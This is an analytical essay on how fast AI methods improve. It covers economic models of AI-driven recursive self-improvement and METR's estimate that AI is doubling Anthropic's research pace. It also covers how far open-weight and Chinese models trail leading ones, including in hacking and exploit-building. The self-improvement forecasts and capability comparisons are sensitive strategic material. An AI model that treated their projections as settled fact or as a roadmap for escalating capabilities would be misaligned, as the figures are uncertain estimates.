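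The history of reasoning models suggests how long a large private advantage might last. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing thread, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) notes that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. He suspects that both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, the method gave OpenAI an advantage for about a year before Anthropic caught up and overtook it. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems that help with its research.

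Labs can also accumulate progress that their rivals don't see. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research it had accumulated all at once. A rival that saw only the released models would have seen a sudden jump, even if the research had advanced steadily.

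AI companies try to keep such information from each other. When the evaluation group METR examined how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated aim, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic evidently thinks its methods give it an advantage and that others could copy them quickly if they learned about them.

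### What this means for a rival with less compute

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and both sides' compute grows 4.3-fold a year. If methods never improved, the follower would be about 19 months behind, the time its compute takes to grow tenfold. If methods also improve sixfold a year at every scale and both sides get the improvements at once, the lag falls to about eight and a half months, because the compute needed for each level of capability falls while the follower is working towards it. If the leader instead keeps every new method secret for six months, the lag is about 12 months, but it doesn't keep growing as long as the six-month delay stays the same.

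The follower does worse if progress depends on scale as Gundlach and colleagues describe. If both sides already have the method and its benefit grows only because their training runs get larger, nothing becomes cheaper for the follower over time, and its lag goes back up to 19 months.

Scale-dependent methods also widen the capability gap at any given moment. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic gains from 2012 to 2023 were about 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOPs and 3,360-fold for one of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. On average, the gain grows by a factor of 2.3 for each tenfold increase in compute. A leader with ten times the follower's compute therefore has an advantage that would have required 23 times the follower's compute with the old methods. That ratio stays at 23 if both sides' compute grows equally fast, so these methods don't make the two sides diverge indefinitely.

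They may also be harder for the follower to discover. Gundlach and colleagues note that such a method can look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse, so a developer may need a lot of compute to recognise its value. But a follower that learns of the leader's result can skip the search.

Reductions in training compute help a follower most when a task has a fixed difficulty. If the compute required falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOPs today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. A state that wants software to recognise a known type of tank can wait until training it takes less compute. If its software has to defeat an opponent's, the difficulty rises as the opponent improves, and the opponent can use the same methods with more compute.

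Limiting a rival's chips also becomes less effective as the compute needed for a given capability falls. After Anthropic disclosed its compute figures, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that they undermined proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models, and that the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Even so, if methods improve sixfold a year and reach everyone, a state restricted to a tenth of the compute that some capability now requires could train a model with that capability after about 15 months without more chips. The restriction would hold the state back for longer if the new methods stayed secret or worked well only in training runs too large for its chips.

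## Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research

Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from years in which people did nearly all the research. As AI systems do more of the research, better AI leads to better methods, which lead to better AI. This feedback loop is the strongest mechanism by which gains in AI could compound. Whether it accelerates progress for long depends mainly on how quickly good ideas run out and on whether AI systems doing research can keep making progress without more chips.

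### The research equation

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, adapt a standard economic model of research to AI:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of a developer's algorithms, and doubling it has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. K is the compute available for experiments, L is researchers' labour, and F combines the two into an amount of research effort. The constant θ sets the overall speed.

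The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the work that teams duplicate when they pursue some of the same ideas at the same time. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the pace.

The exponent φ determines whether ideas get harder to find. If φ is 1, a fixed amount of effort improves the algorithms by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, that percentage falls as the algorithms get better. If φ is 0.5, for example, the same effort yields a tenth of the original percentage gain once the algorithms are 100 times better.

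Now suppose that an AI system can do everything a human researcher does, and that running one copy takes c units of compute when A is 1. A developer with H human researchers and K_inf units of compute for running AI then has

L = H + A · K_inf / c

Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, and those researchers raise A further. Whitfill and Wu ask whether this loop could produce explosive growth without new chips or staff, which they call a software-only intelligence explosion.

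### Whether AI labour can replace chips

AI researchers may produce ideas much faster than a fixed number of chips can test them. How much this slows them down depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well extra labour can make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu use the formula

F = [γK^s + (1 − γ)L^s]^(1/s), with s = (σ − 1)/σ

where γ is the weight on compute. If both inputs have equal weight, a 100-fold increase in labour with no extra compute has the following effects.

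| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 1 | 10× | no limit |
| 2 | 30× | no limit |

The elasticity is plausibly above 1 if researchers with more time can design better experiments or learn the same things from smaller ones, and plausibly below 1 if they eventually have to test every good idea at large scale.

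When σ is above 1 and AI does most of the research, growth becomes explosive if φ + λ is above 1. This sum plays the same role as the exponent p in the simple model of compounding. When σ is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort, and growth becomes explosive only if φ alone is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have caused explosive growth without AI.

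One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and chips between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to keep costs down uses more of whichever input has become relatively cheaper. σ is above 1 if the company's compute per employee rises by more than 1 per cent when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. The 27 yearly observations gave an estimate of 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

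But frontier models grew enormously over that decade, and researchers may learn little about a large model from an experiment on a small one. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore measured research compute by the number of near-frontier training runs it could pay for. Although calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, near-frontier experiments became more expensive. The companies still shifted their spending from staff towards compute, which suggests that staff could not easily replace the experiments. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

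Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They point out that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important innovations helped more at larger scale. This also favours the second version, since small experiments would have understated the value of those innovations.

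However, the second version uses worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant over time. If the true ratio changed much, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. A value of 0.89 would limit how far the feedback loop could go. Both results rest on too few observations to rule out a sustained acceleration or make a strong case for one.

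AI might also loosen the constraint by learning more from small experiments. If it could learn as much from a run a thousandth of the usual size, the same chips would support 1,000 times as many useful experiments. But research would hit the limit again unless AI kept getting better at this.

### Two conditions for sustained acceleration

Whitfill and Wu's loop starts when AI can do all of a researcher's work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks what happens while AI can do only part of it. He also objects that the standard equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to a brilliant one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

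Tadepalli distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or staff.

Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of research tasks using almost no compute, but people have to do the rest, and research needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. If all the researchers move to the remaining tenth, research becomes at most ten times as fast, however efficient the AI gets. If AI instead learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more kinds of work, so the AI does less of each and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

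Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The capability return is the same figure for the limit that human-only tasks place on research. Each doubling of research produces more improvement than the next doubling requires if the return is above 1, and less if it is below 1. Research needs both kinds of improvement, so the smaller return determines whether progress accelerates.

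To calculate the efficiency return, he compares how fast AI's efficiency improves, which he estimates at about 2.5-fold a year, with how fast staff numbers at leading developers have grown, about 2.4-fold a year. He gets a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure. Anthropic sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each, but published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. If AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The resulting capability return is 3.45, well above the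 threshold.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of them, and efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 per cent. He warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain to support such an estimate.

The yearly rate of efficiency improvement matters most. One of his four sources uses only the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' study that did not depend on scale. Used alone, that source would give an efficiency return of about 0.1, and the loop would fade quickly. His preferred source, based on the falling price of running open-weight models, would give 1.36. Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold yearly gain would give about 2.1, but it concerns the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on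 the compute needed to run one.

Tadepalli's model omits experimental compute, so the 49 per cent figure doesn't account for perhaps the most serious obstacle. But the model also gives little weight to AI becoming better than any human at choosing what to research, which some forecasters expect to drive the acceleration. It treats this improvement only as greater efficiency at a task AI could already do.

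### Where the loop could get stuck

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists five resources that could limit recursive self-improvement. Human labour could run short if AI still lacks research taste, the judgement needed to choose promising ideas. Developers could run out of chips for experiments, for running AI researchers or for training the next model. They could also lack good data, though the paper cites an argument that most algorithmic progress reduces the amount of data a model needs.

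Chips for experiments already take up a lot of developers' budgets. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs, while the rest went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Two of the co-authors, Whitfill and Wu, have tried to measure the elasticity of substitution, but the paper calls their attempt inconclusive.

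Counting chips as a research input also weakens Tadepalli's result. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of spending. They cite estimates that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models and that the supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If a developer's chip supply grows at that rate and chips account for the other two-thirds of its spending, its research input grows almost threefold a year. Tadepalli's efficiency return then falls from 1.07 to about 0.85, which is too low for sustained acceleration.

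Bottlenecks can also make an acceleration temporary. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole run 1.8 times as efficient, but another tenfold improvement adds only 9 per cent. Some processes also have a natural limit. If software already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, that share can at most double.

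AI progress may also speed up mainly in work whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code. In military competition, this would probably matter more for hacking than for recognising camouflaged vehicles, where developers still need battlefield data.

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly calculated how strong the loop is now. They found that one extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for progress to keep accelerating by itself. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. That would make the loop about 60 per cent as strong as it needs to be, though Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger.

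### Evidence from inside Anthropic

That calculation relies on engineers' reports, which can mislead. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey about the usefulness of AI models provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were crude, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to them.

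Measures of output may also overstate the speedup. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025. Thomas Kwa, who has worked on METR's time-horizon measurements, argues that this need not mean eight times as much research progress, though he notes that others at METR disagree. If half of research is coding and the other half can't go faster, even instant coding would at most double the pace. The extra code would then have to be less useful on average, for instance because engineers try more ideas that don't work.

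METR's November 2026 assessment is much stronger evidence because its staff saw internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

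METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

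Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that there had been no lasting change of pace.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to it in late 2025. That fits nostalgebraist's suspicion that Anthropic was adopting large-scale reinforcement learning at the time.

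When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress and make the headline figure too high, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

The public can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted evidence that includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, which economists need to test their models. It also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities, before METR reached a conclusion. Mowshowitz reads METR as having found neither a bottleneck nor diminishing returns strong enough to stop further acceleration, but he notes that the supporting analysis is redacted.

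Even if all the evidence were public, a doubled pace would not show that the loop can sustain itself. The economists' condition requires progress to accelerate with fixed chips and staff, but Anthropic's compute kept growing. The data also cover too short a time to distinguish a one-time increase in pace from continuing acceleration. The next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate if the pace stays at its new level, or 28 years' worth if it doubles again each year.

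METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon might. The benchmarks cover well-specified tasks, and many are close to saturation. It is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to other abilities.

### Anthropic's threshold and the revised forecasts

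According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

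In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to its assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones.

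METR's result surprised many forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz's later post, *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), describes how several people brought their forecasts forward in response to METR.

The AI Futures Project made one of the largest changes. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

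The main evidence for these forecasts is the estimate that AI is already speeding up one developer's research, so they don't independently confirm METR's finding. They also depend on the acceleration continuing. Cotra similarly writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, and METR's published figures don't show whether that has changed.

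### What the loop means for a rival

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in 2025 that because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Whitfill and Wu quote this as an example of what people in the industry expect. But this feedback loop also helps a follower that can use the leader's models for its own research.

Suppose that research speed depends only on the best AI a developer can use, and that two developers have the same compute. The leader's capability doubles every year, the follower is six months behind, and the leader releases each model three months after it starts using it. The follower uses these released models, so it advances at the speed the leader had three months earlier, faster than its own models would allow. Its lag falls to 4.4 months after one year and 3.7 months after two, and approaches three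 months.

If the leader keeps its models to itself, the follower has to rely on its own. With equal compute and no leak of methods, the follower stays six months behind, but the gap in capability widens because, at twice the old pace, six months brings as much progress as a year used to.

A leader with more compute can widen its lead. Once AI does nearly all the research, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips for experiments and for running AI researchers has about a tenth of the research effort in the research equation, assuming the same level of algorithms. If λ, the exponent on research effort, is 0.5, the follower needs about 3.2 times as long to make the same progress, so it falls further behind every year unless it can copy the leader's methods.

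A shortage of chips holds a follower back under both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. If labour can't replace experiments, even free access to the leader's best model won't help a follower that has too few chips to test its ideas. If labour can replace experiments, the follower needs more AI researchers, and it needs chips to run them.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a separate economic loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data. They consider it self-evident that this already happens within individual firms. A company that withholds its best models from customers to keep rivals from using them gives up some of that revenue, so it may have less to spend on compute unless a government or investors make up the difference.

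## Observed gaps between leading developers and their rivals

If small gains in AI compounded into lasting leads, rivals should fall further behind the best developers every year. Researchers have mostly measured this gap as a lag, the time since the leader had the capabilities its rival has now. Estimates since 2024 range from about two to ten months, depending on the models and tests, and don't show the lag growing steadily. The lag does seem longer on tests that developers can't see in advance.

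### Lags on public indexes

Most of these measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. They also roughly compare China with the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese and the strongest closed models are American.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days each major open-weight release since May 2024 trailed the first publicly available closed model to match its score on an index that combines many tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95 days behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

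A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a long lag in a country's open-weight models does not necessarily mean the country is behind.

The gap in points varies even more. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Chinese developers released no flagship model for more than two months in 2026, and that many people came to doubt that open models could catch up with closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro then cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3 on another index. Willison (2026) gives the scores in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* as 55 for Kimi and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

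Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months for the period from January to May 2026. The lag may have grown slightly, but the estimates are imprecise. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model in the May data, includes the levels of both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all the models alike, so it matters less for the lag.

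The gap rose from about 7 to 8 index points, but the October and May scores may not be on the same scale. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were roughly 7 points apart in October but are only 2.7 points apart in the May scores.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the widest gap on record, 9.8 months, at the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, while *How far behind are open models?* finds the narrowest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1 four weeks later, in January 2025. The eight-month difference reflects the type of model released rather than a sudden advance by DeepSeek. V3 was a conventional model that matched a closed model from early 2024, while R1 was a reasoning model, a type that American companies had only just introduced.

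The lead among the American companies is small and keeps changing. In Epoch AI's May scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 156, and Meta's Muse Spark scored 155. 佘 describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google taking turns in the lead in September and October. If small leads compounded, rivals would find it hard to overtake the leader this often.

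### Lags on tests that developers cannot see

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds longer lags. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine sets of problems, two of them non-public. The model matched GPT-5, released eight months earlier, whereas by DeepSeek's own results it matched American models released only two months earlier.

The difference comes largely from which tests each side used. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it didn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. In CAISI's overall ratings, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given problem were more than 12 times V4 Pro's.

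*How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions can leak into the training data. The longer lags are probably the better guide for military purposes, since a model used in war will face unpublished problems.

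CAISI later found a smaller gap. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. But the July tests no longer included abstract reasoning, on which V4 Pro had scored 46 per cent against GPT-5.5's 79, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the tests changed.

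CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about level in hacking with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found a four-month lag on separate hacking tasks, and a lag of almost seven months on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. One would expect a longer lag on long operations if a single failed step can stop an attack, but AISI considers the simulation results weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

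AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the newer estimate doesn't show that the lag lengthened again after July.

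The table compares earlier and later values from the same series.

| Source | What it compares | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Open and closed models, general index | 4.3 months (January 2025) | 2.1 months (November 2026) |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Open and closed models, general index | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 3.4 months (June 2026) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general index | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (January–May 2026) |
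| CAISI | Chinese and American models, several fields | 8 months (April 2026) | 6 months (June 2026) |
| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–10 months (2025) | 4–7 months (mid-2026) |

Four of the five lags got shorter. Each trend is based on only a few models, and a different starting date could reverse some of them. Raschka's series, for example, would show almost no change if it started with Llama 3.1 in 2024. But if rivals had been steadily losing ground, most of the lags should have grown over one or two years rather than shrunk.

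### Convergence on leaderboards

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, looked at a much larger set of developers. Their main data come from LM Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes are used to give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of the time. The dataset covers 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, in eight categories including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

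Whenever a developer released a new model, they compared its improvement in each category with how far the developer had trailed its best rival there. They fitted the equation

Δθ = η + γ + β · gap + remainder

where Δθ is the improvement, η captures how much this developer usually gains in the category, and γ captures how much everyone gained in it that quarter. They estimated β at 0.48, so a developer that trailed by an extra 10 points gained an extra 4.8 with its next release. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study.

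Chance could produce some of this pattern. If a model gets an unluckily low rating, its successor will probably seem to improve a lot. Raman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that noise alone doesn't explain the pattern. They don't claim to show that competition on the leaderboard caused it.

They also found that between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 per cent, over the 20th by 61 per cent and over the 50th by 66 per cent. These figures partly reflect a larger field, since 50th place out of 400 is nearer the top than 50th out of 100. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold, so the narrowing isn't just due to a few companies releasing many similar models. But newcomers would raise that number even if no existing company had caught up.

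Votes may also fail to reflect real differences between models. For example, two models can plan a holiday equally well even though only one of them can break into a well-defended network.

Weber argues that the best product attracts users whose data improve it further. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, models within 150 rating points of the leader handled 70 per cent of the traffic that Raman and colleagues could match to ratings, so quality did attract users. But traffic also spread across more developers, whose effective number, a count that gives less weight to those with small shares, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter handles only some of the world's AI use, and its users can switch models unusually easily.

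Developers kept some of their particular strengths and weaknesses as their overall ratings converged. Cohere, for instance, did consistently better in creative writing than expected from its overall rating. A state could therefore match its rival's overall rating and still be well behind in a skill it needs.

Raman and colleagues also modelled when followers catch up. Each developer in their model spreads its investment over several capabilities to win as many comparisons as it can. They prove that all gaps eventually vanish if returns to investment diminish towards zero and laggards improve enough where they trail. The second condition holds if a developer that is far behind can still improve a lot by investing more, every kind of investment helps every capability at least a little, and the cost of extra investment doesn't rise too steeply. A laggard then improves in each period by at least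 a fixed fraction of its gap.

This result depends on diminishing returns. As with diffusion in Gan's model, a follower whose gains are proportional to its gap never fully catches up while the leader keeps advancing at a steady pace. The gap disappears only if the leader's gains shrink towards zero, so the proof would not apply if AI-assisted research kept those gains growing. The theory explains why convergence is likely if returns diminish, but it gives no reason to think they will.

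### How followers keep up

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is the best-known case of a follower catching up quickly. R1, which anyone could download, was comparable to o1-preview, the reasoning model OpenAI had released 130 days earlier, in September 2024. Rivals couldn't simply train on o1-preview's reasoning, because OpenAI showed users only a summary of it. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

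DeepSeek gave its model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and reinforced the successful attempts. OpenAI had already shown that training a model to reason could work. Knowing this helps a follower even without the details, because the follower can concentrate on one promising approach instead of trying ten. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits DeepSeek with switching to reasoning models extremely quickly and releasing one before many American companies did.

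DeepSeek then published R1 and a paper describing how it was trained. It also trained smaller models released by Alibaba and Meta on R1's answers, which made them much better at reasoning.

That last technique is distillation, in which developers send a stronger model a large number of questions, discard the bad answers and train their own model to reproduce the rest. This spares them much of the trial and error that the first developer went through. OpenAI alleged in January 2025 that DeepSeek had distilled its models too, but how much distillation contributed to R1 is not publicly known.

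The same dispute surrounds Moonshot, which attributes Kimi K3's improvement to original changes in the model's architecture. According to 佘, American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI all stepped up their efforts against distillation in the two months before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared. 佘 regards its release despite these efforts as proof that Chinese progress doesn't depend on distillation. The evidence is weak, because Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defences went up, and a developer can both distil a rival's model and improve its own architecture. Still, K3.1 Pro's lag at release was a month shorter than K3's, so the defences had not visibly slowed Moonshot by then.

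Open weights let followers skip even more of the work, because they can start from a finished model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that releasing K3's weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers and help Moonshot compete with American companies that keep their weights private. In an arms race, a leading follower that releases its weights also advances everyone behind it, including states that could never have trained such a model.

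Repeating a result also tends to take much less compute than achieving it first. In Epoch AI's May data, Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.2 and took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train. Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released six and a half months earlier, scored 147.4 and took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, about 86 times as much. The estimate for GPT-5, which scored 150, is about 11 times that for Kimi K2.5.

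Epoch AI marks both American compute figures as speculative. Even so, if methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, half a year of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 2.4. Distillation, tuning to public tests and differences in developers' efficiency could all explain part of the remaining compute gap.

### What could make the gap widen

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Likely reasons include US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, and much heavier spending by American companies.

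The earlier arithmetic for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute suggests how far behind such a shortage might put a developer. Suppose a Chinese developer trains with 1/7.2 of an American rival's compute, both increase their compute 4.3-fold a year, and both get sixfold better methods every year at the same time. The Chinese developer would then be about 7.3 months behind. That is close to CAISI's estimates of six and eight months, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because national totals include the chips that run models for customers and each country divides its chips among several developers.

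In this calculation, a constant shortage of chips produces a constant lag. Controls would make China keep falling further behind only if the ratio kept growing. If it rose from 7.2 to 20 and stayed there, the lag would lengthen to about 11 months and then stop growing.

The controls have not visibly lengthened the lag so far. They had been in place for more than two years when DeepSeek released R1, and for four years when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose lag was half as long as R1's. The controls may still have slowed Chinese developers, who might otherwise have been level with American ones or ahead. Interconnects writes that Moonshot competes with Anthropic and OpenAI "with far, far fewer resources". Having fewer chips would matter more if AI systems came to do most of the research.

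Secrecy could lengthen the lag even if chips stayed the same. In the same calculation, the lag grows from 7.3 months to between ten and eleven if American developers keep each new method to themselves for six months. Publishing a model reveals less than publishing a method, but it still shows rivals what is possible and gives them outputs to train on.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued prematurely in June that freely available models had made such limits pointless. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57 points and GLM-5.2, then probably the best open-weight model, at 21.

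The advantage didn't last long. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Restricting Mythos Preview seems to have given defenders a head start of about five months. Fasano and colleagues say defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

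### What the measured lags leave out

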